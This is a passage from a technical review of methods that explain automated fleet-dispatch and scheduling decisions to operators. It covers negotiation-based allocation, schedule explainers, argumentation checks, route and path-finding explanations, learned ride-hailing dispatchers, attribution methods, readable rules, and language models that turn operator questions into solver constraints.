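Zahedi and colleagues use a simulated negotiation both to allocate tasks and to explain the result. Their software has data on how burdensome each task is for each team member, and it simulates the members taking turns to propose allocations. A member rejects a proposal if they could expect a better deal later, and the next member then makes another. The software works backwards from the last possible proposal to find an allocation that everybody would accept. If someone objects and suggests a different allocation (a foil), the software restarts the negotiation from that foil and draws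 the result as a tree, showing who would refuse, what they would propose instead and where the bargaining would end. The person who objected always ends up no better off than under the original allocation.

In one example, two people divide five tasks between them, and the one with tasks 2 and 5 would like to keep only task 5. The software needs three steps to show why the teammate would not agree. Two people can divide five tasks in 32 ways, and the longest explanation in the two-person tests had 8 steps out of a possible 31. Ten robots can divide ten tasks in ten billion ways, and Zahedi and colleagues give no running times that would show how large a problem the method can handle.

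Robots have no interests of their own to bargain for, so the method would fit best where several companies' fleets compete for work on one site. Even there, its explanations are accurate only if the fleet manager allocates jobs by simulated negotiation. If the fleet manager minimises weighted minutes instead, a tree of offers and refusals describes negotiations that did not happen.

### Naming the jobs that came first

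An operator may want to know only what the vehicles were doing instead, without seeing a second plan. In *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules*, Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues (2022) produce such answers with a tool called EXPRES. They built it for the bank J.P. Morgan, where employees request desks in an office that cannot seat everyone. The structure of this workforce scheduling problem carries over to fleets if vehicles replace desks and jobs replace employees.

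The bank ranks requests for a minimum number of office days first, followed by important meetings, days with a working group, and preferences for a certain weekday. EXPRES takes the finished schedule and one refused request, and finds all the desk assignments that blocked that request. For each assignment, it must choose as the reason exactly one satisfied request that concerns that assignment and ranks at least as high as the refused one. It picks the permitted combination of reasons with the lowest sum of ranks, where the most important type counts as 1 and the least important as 4.

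Edith, for example, would like to come in on Thursday. All five desks that day went to other people: George, Bob and Charlie because of their minimum number of days, Alice because of a meeting, and Fei because of a working group. The ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8. A template turns the result into a sentence and can leave out the names to protect privacy.

For schedules with 50 employees, EXPRES produced an explanation in less than half a second on average. It is fast because it never solves the scheduling problem again. Managers took about three minutes to write each explanation by hand, even for much smaller teams, so EXPRES could save considerable skilled labour where staff have to answer many questions about schedules.

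EXPRES's speed makes its explanations somewhat less faithful to how the solver decided. Every reason is true, in that Alice did have a meeting and meetings do outrank weekday preferences, but the solver weighed all the requests together and EXPRES picks its reasons afterwards. If Alice's meeting is confidential, the software can cite her working group instead, which raises the sum to 9 and still counts as a valid explanation. In the tests with ten employees, a refused weekday preference had 44.5 valid explanations on average, and any two of them typically differed in about two of the five reasons. The operator learns that the refusal is consistent with the ranking, but not how much worse the schedule would have been if the request had been granted.

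When a schedule is only approximately optimal, a true explanation can make a poor plan look well justified. Suppose a routine job waits while two robots carry out urgent ones. The explanation "Both robots were on urgent jobs" is true even if a better plan would have completed all three jobs on time. Pozanco and colleagues assume an optimal schedule, and without that assumption their method could produce misleading explanations of this kind.

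EXPRES found no explanation in about 35% of the ten-employee problems with a refused request for a minimum number of days. Nothing outranks this type of request, so only another satisfied request of the same type can serve as a reason, and the schedules were so full that few of these existed. In a fleet, the same problem would affect the most urgent jobs, which are the ones an operator is most likely to ask about.

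### Testing moves and swaps

A third approach tests whether a small change would improve the plan. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios, Misener and Toni, 2018) develops it for the problem of sharing jobs among machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. The method borrows a structure from the study of debate, treating each possible assignment, such as "vehicle 1 does job 3", as an argument. Two assignments "attack" each other if they conflict, for instance by giving the same job to different vehicles. A plan is workable if no assignment in it attacks another and every assignment left out is attacked by one in the plan. The second condition ensures that every job gets a vehicle.

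The software then adds attacks for inefficiency. Suppose vehicle 1 has two 6-minute jobs and vehicle 2 has two 5-minute jobs, so they finish after 12 and 10 minutes. Moving a 6-minute job to vehicle 2 would keep it busy for 16 minutes, so no move helps. But swapping a 6-minute job for a 5-minute one would let both vehicles finish after 11 minutes.

The general test uses the vehicles' finishing times, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and the lengths of the two jobs, *p*₁ and *p*₂. If vehicle 1 finishes last and has the longer job, a swap helps whenever *C*₁ + *p*₂ is greater than *C*₂ + *p*₁. Here 12 + 5 = 17 is greater than 10 + 6 = 16, so the software draws an attack from vehicle 2's job to vehicle 1's. The attack is also the explanation, since it identifies the two assignments to swap.

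Checking a plan this way takes at most *n*²*m*² steps, times a constant, where *n* is the number of jobs and *m* the number of vehicles. Doubling both multiplies this limit by 16. For 1,000 jobs and 20 vehicles, the limit is 400 million steps times the constant, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. Finding the best plan from scratch has no such limit. These figures are calculated upper limits, not measured running times.

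*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to workers who travel between jobs, which brings it closer to fleet dispatch. The researchers developed it with Terranova, an Italian company that sells software to utilities. Their version also checks the order of each worker's jobs and whether the worker has the necessary skills and equipment. The limit on the number of steps still grows with *n*²*m*² as long as the lists of skills and tools are short.

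One of their test questions shows how travel affects the calculation. Four jobs are at points A (6, 2), B (5, 5), C (0, 7) and D (3, 2), and both workers start and end at (0, 0). Worker 1 visits only B, a round trip of 14.1 units. Worker 2 visits C, D and A, a trip of 22.2 units. If C moves to worker 1, the trips become 19.5 and 12.9 units, so the longest trip is almost 3 units shorter. The software can find this by comparing only the detour that C adds to one trip with the distance it saves on the other.

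Unlike methods that rely on an optimal plan, this one works well with suboptimal plans. If a quick improvement exists, the software reports that the operator has a point and shows the change to make. The method also suits plans that change during the day. When a worker calls in sick or a tool breaks, a coordinator edits the schedule by hand, and the software checks the new version in the same way as the original. The answer accurately describes the plan but does not explain how the optimiser produced it.

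A plan can pass every test and still not be the best. Suppose vehicle 1 has two jobs of 10 minutes, and vehicle 2 has jobs of 6, 6, 3 and 3 minutes, so they finish after 20 and 18 minutes. No single move or swap would get all the jobs done sooner. But if vehicle 1 trades one 10-minute job for a 6 and a 3, both vehicles finish after 19 minutes. The software should therefore tell the operator only that no single move or swap would help, not that the plan is the best possible.

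Leigh and colleagues ran into this limit. For some questions, people found better schedules by hand than the tool first suggested. In another case, a job needed two instruments that belonged to different workers. Moving the job could not solve the problem because one instrument was always in the wrong place, and the tool's suggestions repeated in a loop. The solution was to move an instrument first.

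### Why this leg, and why is the robot waiting?

Operators who watch vehicles on a map are likely to ask about movements. *RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) addresses questions of the form "Why did the vehicle go from B to C and not from B to D?" The software keeps the route up to B, sends the vehicle to D instead of C, and uses a solver to find the best way to complete the trip. It then compares the two routes on arrival time at the next stop, total length and the share of the remaining stops that the vehicle can still reach.

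In the worked example, a day's sightseeing route in Kyoto goes from the Fushimi Inari shrine to the Ginkaku-ji temple, but the traveller would rather go to Kiyomizu-dera next. The explanation, which the language model GPT-4 writes from the calculated figures, is that this change would mean missing a later stop, the Kyoto state guest house. A delivery dispatcher could learn in the same way which customer would lose out if a van took a different route.

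*RouteExplainer* also labels each leg with a purpose, for example saving distance or keeping to a time window. To label a leg, a solver replans the rest of the trip without the time windows. If the vehicle would still take the same leg, the label is "route length", and otherwise it is "time window". Doing this for every leg takes many calculations, so Kikuta and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the labels instead. It labelled 10,000 routes of 20 or 50 stops in 3 seconds or less, while the solvers took 14 seconds to 12 minutes.

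These times do not include finding the alternative route, which still needs a solver. The network also makes mistakes. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored between about 92 and 95 on routes with time windows, but only 67 to 79 on a harder problem with three possible labels. Trading accuracy for speed looks like a poor choice for a single question, because even the slowest solver averaged less than a tenth of a second per route when working through the batch. An operator asking about one van would hardly notice the wait for the exact labels. The fast version makes sense for a service that answers thousands of customers at once.

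The comparison of the two routes is faithful if the fleet manager's own solver calculates both. The labels reflect the solver less directly, because they come from a rule that Kikuta and colleagues chose, and the network only approximates that rule.

Waiting is harder to explain than turning, because the reason usually involves another robot. *Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization* (Bogatarkan and Erdem, 2020) uses answer set programming. In this method, a programmer states a problem as logical rules and a solver looks for a set of facts that satisfies them. The paper's rules describe a warehouse with charging stations and zones where robots have to drive slowly. The system handles 14 types of question, such as why a robot waits at a certain place, why it does not charge less often, or why no plan exists.

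To answer "Why does Robot 2 wait at cell 8?", the software adds a rule that forbids Robot 2 to wait there and looks for a new plan. If it finds one, it reports that the wait was not necessary and shows the alternative. If it finds none, it allows plans to break the other rules, such as those against collisions and flat batteries, at a penalty. It then searches for the plan with the smallest total penalty and reports which rules that plan breaks.

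In the example, the software finds an equally good plan in which Robot 1 waits at cell 11 instead. The engineer then asks why Robot 1 has to wait. This time there is no alternative, and the explanation is that the two robots would otherwise collide at cell 7 in the first time step and at cell 6 in the second.

In that second answer, Robot 1 has to wait only because the software still applies the previous question's ban on Robot 2 waiting. One of the robots must wait, but without the ban it could be Robot 2, and Robot 1 could set off at once. An operator who saw only the last answer would think that Robot 1 had to be the one to wait. A display that carries rules over from earlier questions should list them.

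The measured times rise steeply with the size of the problem. Each range covers the averages for the different types of question.

| Test | Average time per answer |
|---|---|
| 2 robots, 30 cells | 0.24 to 0.48 seconds |
| 4 robots, 30 cells | 3.4 to 100 seconds |
| 2 robots, 60 cells | 57 to 6,576 seconds |
| 2 robots, 60 cells, search limited to 100 seconds | 47 to 181 seconds |

The question of why a robot does not charge less often took the longest to answer, at an hour and fifty minutes on average. The last row goes above 100 seconds because the limit applies to each search, and some questions need more than one.

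With four robots, the time to answer depended mainly on whether the operator was right. For the types of question where the software always found an alternative plan, answers took an average of 3 to 4 seconds. For the types where it sometimes found none and had to search again with the rules relaxed, the averages ranged from 14 to 100 seconds. This method can therefore take much longer to show that a wait was needed than to confirm that it was unnecessary.

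The reason the software reports for a wait also depends on the penalties for broken rules. Bogatarkan and Erdem weight every broken rule equally by default, and a site that penalized collisions more heavily than missed stops could get a different reason for the same wait. If the time limit cuts the search short, the software may report a collision that a slightly better plan would have avoided. A safe wording would be "the best plan found without the wait leads to this collision."

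### When no plan can serve every job

Sometimes nobody is doing a job because the fleet cannot do all of its jobs. Strahl, Hall and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and the university KU Leuven, built a prototype for such cases. It assigns about 20 teams of workers to between a few dozen and perhaps a thousand activities over 6 to 24 hours. They generated their test cases from historical data, so these tests come closer than the robot studies to the size of a working operation, although the teams are people and not vehicles.

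When the solver finds no valid plan, the software looks for a minimal conflict, meaning a set of requirements that cannot all be met together but could be if any one of them were removed. It starts with all the requirements and removes one. If the rest still cannot all be met, the software leaves that requirement out. Otherwise, it puts the requirement back. Once it has tried every requirement, those that remain form the conflict. For example, three jobs might all have to start at nine o'clock when only two teams have the skills for them.

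The software took an average of 0.60 seconds to find a conflict in a six-hour plan and 1.13 seconds in a 24-hour plan. The conflicts contained about 10 requirements on average in both cases, so a longer plan does not necessarily mean more to read. Ten requirements are still a lot to take in under pressure, so the prototype also draws the activities involved on a chart.

A minimal conflict is a strongly faithful explanation because it proves that no plan could have met all the requirements. But a plan may contain several conflicts, and resolving one can leave others. The prototype can therefore find a set of requirements that, if dropped, would make the whole plan possible. The planner can accept some of these suggestions and ask again. Another option is to give each activity a weight and let the solver leave out the ones that matter least, which makes the decision about priorities explicit.

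The same tests suggest how long it would take to answer a foil at this scale. With six search processes running in parallel, the solver found the best plan in about a second or less on average. With only one, it took up to 15 seconds on average and often reached its 30-second limit without proving that its plan was the best. If an operator's foil is no harder than the original problem, an answer within a second or two seems realistic. But the activities have fixed start times, and a fleet manager that must also choose the order of the jobs and the routes between them faces a harder problem. Strahl and colleagues intend to let the start times vary, and they expect larger problems to become a challenge for the explanations too.

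### Plans that are only good enough, and vehicles that keep moving

Most of these methods assume that the fleet manager has found the best plan. *CE-MRS* assumes only that the plan is the best one for the data the fleet manager received, but its answers still cover only foils that are impossible or no better than the plan. If the fleet manager stops searching when time runs out, the foil can be better than its plan. The software then needs a third answer, which is to report that the foil is better and offer the operator's plan.

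A solver that stops early can often provide a limit on how far its plan is from the best one, and the explanation should include that limit. Suppose the totals of 23 for the plan and 27 for the foil came from a large fleet, and the solver could guarantee only that each was at most 10% above the lowest possible cost. The best plan that includes the foil might then cost as little as 24.5. The fleet manager's plan would still be better, but perhaps by only 1.5 points instead of 4. If the guarantee were only 20%, the foil could cost as little as 22.5, which is less than the plan's 23, so the operator might be right to prefer it.

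If the fleet manager spends 30 seconds calculating its own plan and 2 seconds on the foil, the foil may look worse simply because the software had less time to search. Giving both the same time would be fairer but would slow down the answer.

None of these tests measured what happens when vehicles move while the software is computing its answer. In the two-vehicle example, suppose the operator asks two minutes after the vehicles have set off. Vehicle 2 is now 4 minutes from A and would still need 15 minutes to reach B. Vehicle 1 is 3 minutes from B, but it has been driving away from A and is now 6 minutes from it. Keeping the current assignment gives a weighted total of 3 × 4 + 3 = 15, while swapping the vehicles gives 3 × 6 + 15 = 33.

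The foil was 4 points worse when the fleet manager made its decision, and it is 18 points worse now. The software calculates the first figure from its saved inputs, and that figure shows whether the decision was sound. The operator uses the second figure to decide whether to step in, and it goes out of date as the vehicles move. An answer that takes 100 seconds could still be useful for checking the decision, but it would be out of date for deciding whether to step in.

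## Computer tests on learned dispatchers and readable rules

Solving the dispatch problem again with the operator's choice built in works only if the fleet manager has a stated objective, which a learned policy that picks destinations directly lacks. The policy's choices reflect what worked out well in training, often much later, when a vehicle turned out to be close to its next customer. It may send a vehicle past a waiting job because of customers who have not called yet, and the operator's screen does not show that prediction.

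Some companies feed a learned number into an ordinary optimiser, while others let one neural network produce the whole assignment. Much of the evidence comes from ride-hailing with human drivers, who, unlike driverless cars, can refuse or cancel a trip.

### How a learned dispatcher reaches an assignment

Lyft, a North American ride-hailing company, takes the first approach. As Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues explain in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023), its software estimates how much a free driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another $150, the value of being there at that time is $225. The score for matching a driver with a rider is

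fare + (1 − *c*) × (γ*ᵈ* × value at the destination − value at the driver's current position).

Here *c* is the chance that someone cancels, *d* is the length of the trip, and γ is a discount that makes later earnings count for less. Every few seconds, an optimiser finds the assignment of feasible pairs with the highest total score.

Suppose a driver is in a zone worth $100 and two riders are waiting nearby. The scores below leave out cancellations and the discount.

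| | Fare | Value at destination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride to the suburbs | $20 | $80 | $0 |
| Ride downtown | $15 | $110 | $25 |

The driver gets the downtown ride. An operator who asks why can see that its destination outweighed its lower fare. The two rides would tie if the value of being downtown fell to $85. Solving again with a foil also works here, because the optimiser still maximises a stated total.

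The $110 is harder to explain because the software learned it from a great many earlier trips. After each match, the software moves the value of the starting point a small step towards the fare plus the value of the destination. The figure keeps changing, so the record of each decision has to include it.

Lyft kept this part simple by calculating the value as a weighted sum of entries for map zones, times of day and vehicle types, which engineers can look up or draw as a map. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep learning well suited to the task but "not transparent enough" for such a critical component. In tests that switched the new method on and off across Lyft's markets, requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. The company estimates the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

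The Chinese company DiDi used a similar design for the dispatcher described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022). Its score is the chance that the ride goes ahead, multiplied by a weighted sum of the fare and the gain in future value, minus a penalty for things such as pickup distance. Driver income rose by 1.3% in live tests, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports no gain or a slight loss in the smallest markets.

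Two details of this design could mislead an operator who sees only the scores. The software rescales each part of the score against its recent average, so the same driver and rider can get a different score an hour later. Before the optimiser runs, the software also removes pairs unlikely to lead to a completed ride, and it adjusts the cut-off during the day. The true reason a driver wasn't chosen may therefore be that the optimiser never considered the pair.

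DiDi has since tested a network that makes the whole assignment itself, described in *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The network picks a driver-rider pair, rules out every other pair that includes either of them, and picks again from those left, so each score depends on the earlier picks. When the researchers fixed the scores at their first-step values and gave them to an ordinary optimiser, the share of requests that ended in a completed ride fell by about 3% in simulation. The first-step scores alone would therefore be a poor explanation of the final assignment.

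The order of the picks in the log is no better a guide to priority. An early pick blocks later ones, but the researchers shuffled the order during training because it has no business meaning. The log should also record whether the network or DiDi's older system made the decision, because the older system takes over when the network fails or runs out of time.

Amazon's DeepFleet models forecast how robots will move towards goals they already have, and do not assign the goals themselves. Amazon trained them to match recorded movements rather than to find efficient ones, so they contain no estimate of an assignment's value. They could still help explain a decision by forecasting the traffic that another choice would have caused.

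### Which inputs raised the score

Feature attribution divides a network's output among its inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the average output and measures how much the output changes as each input becomes known. The change can depend on which inputs were already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

Suppose a learned mine dispatcher gives a shovel a score of 74, against an average of 50. The score would be 60 if only the empty queue were known, and 54 if only the truck's full tank were known. The queue adds 10 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, an average of 15. The tank adds 4 or 14, an average of 9. The two average contributions add up to the 24 points by which the score exceeds 50.

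With 30 inputs there are about a billion combinations, so software has to approximate. SHAP also usually treats the inputs as independent and may test combinations that never occur, such as an empty queue with a 20-minute wait. Because it uses the average case as its baseline, it explains why the chosen shovel scored above average, which doesn't tell an operator why the truck went there instead of to the other shovel.

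The closest test to fleet dispatch used a factory production line. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) applied SHAP and a second attribution method to a learned policy that schedules the line. They concluded that such methods usually link inputs to outputs without showing causes, and that the resulting explanations are hard to prove wrong. For example, if a chart shows that job length mattered most, a planner can't easily check whether that is right.

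Their remedy is for engineers to write down in plain language what the policy should do, based on knowledge of the factory and on the reward, the number that training maximises. The engineers then check each statement against the attributions. Statements that pass can serve as explanations for people without technical training. This takes skilled labour, and the engineers have to repeat it as the policy or the factory changes.

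Attribution can chart how much each input influences a single decision or a series of decisions. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does both for an industrial compressed-air system, and its charts of decision series show how each input's influence changes during operation. For a fleet, such a chart could reveal that battery charge starts to dominate late in a shift. It would still not show how one action serves the longer plan, which Baier and colleagues find missing from attribution.

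A malfunction can also produce an almost empty explanation. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applied SHAP to policies that play video games. One policy for Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout, and its attributions were close to zero. A dispatcher that sent every truck to the same shovel would give a similar result, because none of the inputs would affect its choice.

### Splitting the predicted value

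An operator may care more about what the policy is optimized to achieve than about its inputs. If the reward is a weighted sum of several parts, engineers can have the software predict each part separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends this by also splitting each part according to when it will arrive.

Fleet rewards often have the right form. In *Learning to Dial-a-Ride* (2026), which trains a policy for shared electric vehicles, the cost is a weighted sum of energy, waiting and lateness, less a credit for each customer served. Suppose the policy sends a car to charge while a passenger waits, and the predicted costs, after weighting, are these:

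| | Energy | Waiting | Lateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge first | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Collect the passenger first | 10 | 2 | 12 | 24 |

Charging first adds 7 points of waiting but saves 9 of lateness and 4 of energy. Splitting these figures by time might also show that the lateness would come in about an hour, when the car would otherwise have to stop and charge with several bookings outstanding. An operator who knows those bookings have been cancelled can see at once that the prediction is out of date.

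This kind of answer comes close to the contrastive comparison of two plans, and it is faithful if the policy itself chooses by adding up the predicted parts. If engineers train a separate network afterwards to estimate the parts, the answer is only a forecast of the policy's effects. Even a faithful answer can be wrong about the future, because the policy's predictions can be wrong.

Some rewards are less useful for explaining decisions. *Prospective Action-Resource Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Electric HGV Fleets* (2026) covers electric trucks that share charging stations. Every truck receives the same reward, based on the whole fleet's progress, delays, queues and charging costs. Splitting this reward into its parts could show that shorter queues are expected, but not which truck gives way so that another can charge. Neither study tested explanations.

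DiDi is now testing whether it can do without the hand-written reward. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) describes a system that controls when the company holds back a ride request before matching it. The older version learned from a reward that combined several written objectives, while the new one learns with guidance from a trained reward model. DiDi compared the two in five Brazilian cities with about 100,000 requests a day. An explainer for the new version could no longer take its list of parts from the reward.

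### Running the rejected choice

Software can also test the operator's alternative in a simulator. It saves the fleet's state, forces the alternative, and lets the policy make all later decisions. It then runs the original choice with the same simulated orders and compares the results. This works for any policy, even an opaque one. With the GenMatch network, for example, the software could force the operator's pair as the first pick and let the network complete the assignment. The network doesn't produce an overall score for comparing the two assignments, so the simulator has to supply one.

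The simulation has to run long enough to capture delayed effects. Most of Lyft's measures took two to three hours to settle after the company switched algorithms. A single choice has a smaller effect than a new algorithm, but a ten-minute simulation could miss the benefit of a choice meant to serve later demand.

Liu and colleagues tested two new versions of DiDi's dispatcher in the same city, first in a simulator built from past orders and then with live traffic. The simulator predicted that the full network would raise the share of completed rides by 1.17%, but the live gain was 5.37%. For a version that changed only part of the system, the predicted gain was 0.67% and the live gain was 2.31%. The simulator ranked the two versions correctly but greatly understated both gains. If it is no more accurate on single decisions, an operator can put some trust in its prediction that the operator's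 own choice would have been worse, but very little in its estimate of how much worse.

DeepFleet could serve this purpose in a warehouse. Engineers could change one robot's goal and have the model forecast the next minute of traffic. The best model estimates the share of time lost to congestion well, but its forecast paths are off by 8.7 metres on average, even after allowing for differences in timing. It would therefore predict more reliably whether the aisle would have become busier than whether robot 12 would have blocked robot 30. It also learned from robots run by Amazon's existing software, so it may be less accurate about choices the software would never make.

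The model's forecasts are a particularly poor guide to right of way. The simulation moves the robots one after another, and a robot has to wait if an earlier one has reserved the space it needs. The order in which the program handles the robots, rather than any priority in the real warehouse, can therefore determine which one waits.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

*ReShap* shows how a small decision tree can approximate a network's behaviour. The researchers ran each trained policy through 1,000 games, recorded every situation and the action the policy took, and fitted a tree to the records. They also fitted two other simple models, linear and logistic regression. Trees generally did best, and linear regression was the weakest in most settings.

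One measure of such a copy is its fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the original. Even high fidelity can mislead, because operators don't ask about decisions at random. Suppose a copy has a fidelity of 95%, so it disagrees with the network on 50 of 1,000 decisions. If the operator questions 10 of those 50 because they look odd, and 10 of the other 950, half of the answers will come from a tree that would have sent the vehicle somewhere else.

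The software can catch these cases by running the tree on the saved inputs and withholding its explanation when the tree and the network choose differently. But the two can agree for different reasons. The tree may have tested the length of the queue while the network responded to something else that usually accompanies a short queue. The tree may also be weakest in emergencies, because it learns from recorded runs of the policy, in which a blocked haul road may hardly appear.

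A tree is also hard to understand when its inputs have no clear meaning. In the Atari games, another network first reduced the screen images to 16 unnamed numbers, so a person can apply a test such as "is feature 7 above 0.3?" without knowing what it means. A mine dispatcher's tree is easier to understand in this respect because its inputs include familiar quantities such as fuel level and queue length.

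If the tree performs well enough, the company can switch the network off and run the fleet with the tree instead. The explanation is then always faithful, and the remaining question is how much performance the fleet loses.

### Rules that people can read

Among readable kinds of dispatch logic, only a fixed rule is simpler than a priority score. If a job's score is its urgency times the minutes it has waited, divided by the minutes of driving, an operator can use a calculator to check which of two jobs ranks higher. Assigning the best pair of vehicle and job first, then the next best, is also easier to follow than optimising the whole batch.

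Fuzzy rules replace sharp limits with degrees. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes them for planning drone swarm missions. A battery at 70% might count as "sufficient" to degree 0.6 and "limited" to degree 0.4. One sample rule postpones a task if its risk is high and its priority is low. A common convention sets the rule's strength to the smaller of the two degrees, so if the risk is "high" to degree 0.8 and the priority "low" to degree 0.5, the rule applies with a strength of 0.5. The software then combines all the rules that apply into one recommendation.

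In this proposal, learning can adjust what counts as "high" and how much weight each rule gets, but it cannot rewrite the rules. The explanation is faithful because it comes from the same rules as the decision. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustments could make the system less intuitive. After enough tuning, for example, "low battery" might mean anything under 60%, and an operator who reads the words as usual would misunderstand the rule. The team has planned simulations and tests with operators but has no results yet.

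Genetic programming lets a computer write the rules. It starts with many random formulas built from quantities such as travel time and waiting time, tests each one in simulation, keeps the best, combines or alters them, and repeats. The result might be as short as "waiting time divided by travel time" or fill half a page. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) reviews work that evolves dispatching and routing rules this way. Some researchers simplify the formulas afterwards, and others allow only weighted sums or limit what a formula can combine. All of them call their rules readable because the rules are small, but small size is weaker evidence of readability than a test of whether people understand the rules.

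Goerigk and Hartisch restrict the optimiser. They search at the same time for a few fixed plans and a small decision tree that chooses among them. In tests on Chicago's road network, the tree used current traffic to choose one of two or four routes. When only two routes were available, the tree's single test concerned the traffic on one stretch of road in 91 of 100 cases, often along the shore of Lake Michigan. Anyone can follow a rule such as "if the lakeshore road is slow, take route B", even for a trip that goes nowhere near the lake. But the rule works because traffic there is a sign of traffic elsewhere, so it could fail if a parade closes the lakeshore road.

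Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues (2024), in *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization*, make the trees less rigid, with trees that specify the districts to drive through and leave the exact streets to the user. In a fleet, a tree might set the order in which zones are served, while an optimiser assigns the vehicles. An operator could then read why the zones were served in that order, but not why a particular vehicle was chosen.

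### The price of interpretability

The price of interpretability is the performance lost by requiring logic that people can read. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats it as a trade-off curve, with a different loss for each level of simplicity. In principle, the loss is the difference in performance between the best method of any kind and the best readable rule, but in practice researchers compare the particular systems they have.

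| Readable version | Compared with | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| DiDi in simulation: take the best pair first | Optimiser for the whole batch | 1.3% to 2.4% in the share of rides completed |
| DiDi with live traffic: written value formula and optimiser | One network for everything | About 1.9% in the share of rides completed |
| Artificial road grids: tree chooses among four routes | Free choice among four routes | About 3 percentage points of the possible gain |
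| Chicago, real traffic: tree chooses among four routes | Best route every time | 82% of the possible gain |
| Chicago, artificial traffic: tree chooses districts | Best route every time | 11% to 22% of the possible gain |

The first two rows come from Liu and colleagues, the next two from Goerigk and Hartisch, and the last from the 2024 study of trees that choose districts. "Possible gain" means the improvement from using the best route each time instead of always using the single best fixed route. Losing 82% of it may make trips only slightly longer. For example, if the fixed route took 32 minutes on average and the best routes 30, the tree would recover about 20 seconds of the two minutes, and trips would be 5.5% longer than with the best routes.

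Most of that loss probably comes from having only four routes. On the artificial grids, where the researchers could separate the effect of the four-route limit from that of the readable tree, the tree did almost as well as a free choice among four routes. Real traffic is also less regular than the generated patterns. In the Chicago data, a tree that could test only the day and time recovered 2.7% of the possible gain, so a simple rush-hour rule helped very little.

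Explainable plans also lose more of the possible gain when the rule sets more of the plan. The 2024 study tested trees with four outcomes on a grid of 81 points. When the tree specified the route point by point, the plans achieved about half of the possible gain. When it specified only which of nine districts to cross, they achieved about 90%. With a single district covering the whole grid, they achieved all of it, because the tree no longer determined any of the route. These figures assume that the user always finds the best route within the specified districts, which a real driver would not do.

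DiDi's live test is the best evidence from a working fleet. The version tested was only partly readable because it still used a network to predict whether drivers would accept and whether anyone would cancel. It kept the written formula that turns these predictions into scores and the optimiser that uses the scores. Compared with the older system, it raised the share of completed rides by 1.93%, while the full network raised it by 3.86%. But it shortened pickup times by 4.85%, and the full network shortened them by only 1.84%. A company that cared most about pickup times would therefore do better with the written formula.

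### Whether the loss is worth paying

Goerigk and Hartisch side with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that people should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A readable rule lets workers see in advance what the system will do, and it helps an operator who is puzzled but has no alternative plan in mind. In the 2024 study, Goerigk and colleagues add that people without technical training can spot a missing constraint or a badly set threshold in a readable rule. Lyft's experience suggests that such faults occur. An early version of its matcher overlooked some details of the business and recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases.

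Liu and colleagues think the written formula itself limits the system. Each stage of the older system has a different target, so better predictions may not lead to better assignments, and errors in one stage carry over into the next. The network's advantage over the older system was greatest at the busiest times, when more riders have to wait. For a company that completes 100,000 rides a day, an extra 1.9% is about 1,900 rides.

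But a learned dispatcher does not always improve service. Liu and colleagues also ran five earlier learned methods in their simulator. Four of them completed a smaller share of rides than DiDi's existing system in all three cities, and the fifth did so in two. DiDi's engineers had presumably tuned their own system more carefully than the learned methods, but a company that gives up readable logic for a learned policy could also get worse service.

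The size of the fleet matters too. A hospital whose robots make 200 deliveries a day would gain about four more a day from a 1.9% improvement. If the network also led to one disputed decision a week that took an engineer half a day to reconstruct, the hospital would probably be better off with the rule its staff can read.

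## Tests of language models that explain dispatch decisions

When staff can't read the dispatch logic, an engineer usually has to turn an operator's question into something the software can calculate, then put the result into words. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text and code, can do much of this work. RouteExplainer uses one only to put calculated figures into sentences. Other systems also use one to translate the question. Operators can then ask about things the developers did not foresee, but they get a wrong answer if the model mistranslates the question.

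### From a question to a constraint

Suppose the operator in the two-vehicle example types, "Why didn't the nearest vehicle take job A?" The software sends the language model this question, a description of the dispatch problem and some sample questions with the correct code. The language model replies with a line of code that adds the constraint that vehicle 1 must go to A. The solver runs again with this constraint and finds a best total of 27. The language model then writes an explanation, for example that sending vehicle 1 to A would raise the weighted total from 23 to 27 because vehicle 2 would need 15 minutes to reach B.

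For a question of fact, such as how many robots are charging, the language model writes a database query and the solver does not run. The figures come from either the solver or the database, so the answer is faithful as long as the model's code matches the question and its wording matches the result.

A language model that explains a plan without any results from the solver may give a false reason. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from degree planning, a related task. The software had put a programming course in semester 2, and the question was why it was not in semester 3. Semester 3 would have been equally good, so there was no reason. But the language model, which had the plan and the course data but no result from the solver, answered that the move would upset the order of prerequisites. Similarly,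 a dispatcher who asked why a job went to robot 3 instead of an identical robot 4 could get a confident but false answer about batteries.

Their own method, LLMxMIP, has the solver look for a plan that makes the change the user wants and is at least as good as the original. If one exists, the software reports that the alternative is just as good. Otherwise it finds a minimal set of conflicting requirements, as the Airbus prototype does, and the language model writes the explanation from that set. In the two-vehicle example, vehicle 1 cannot go to A if B must also get a vehicle and the total must stay at 23 or below, because vehicle 2 is 15 minutes from B.

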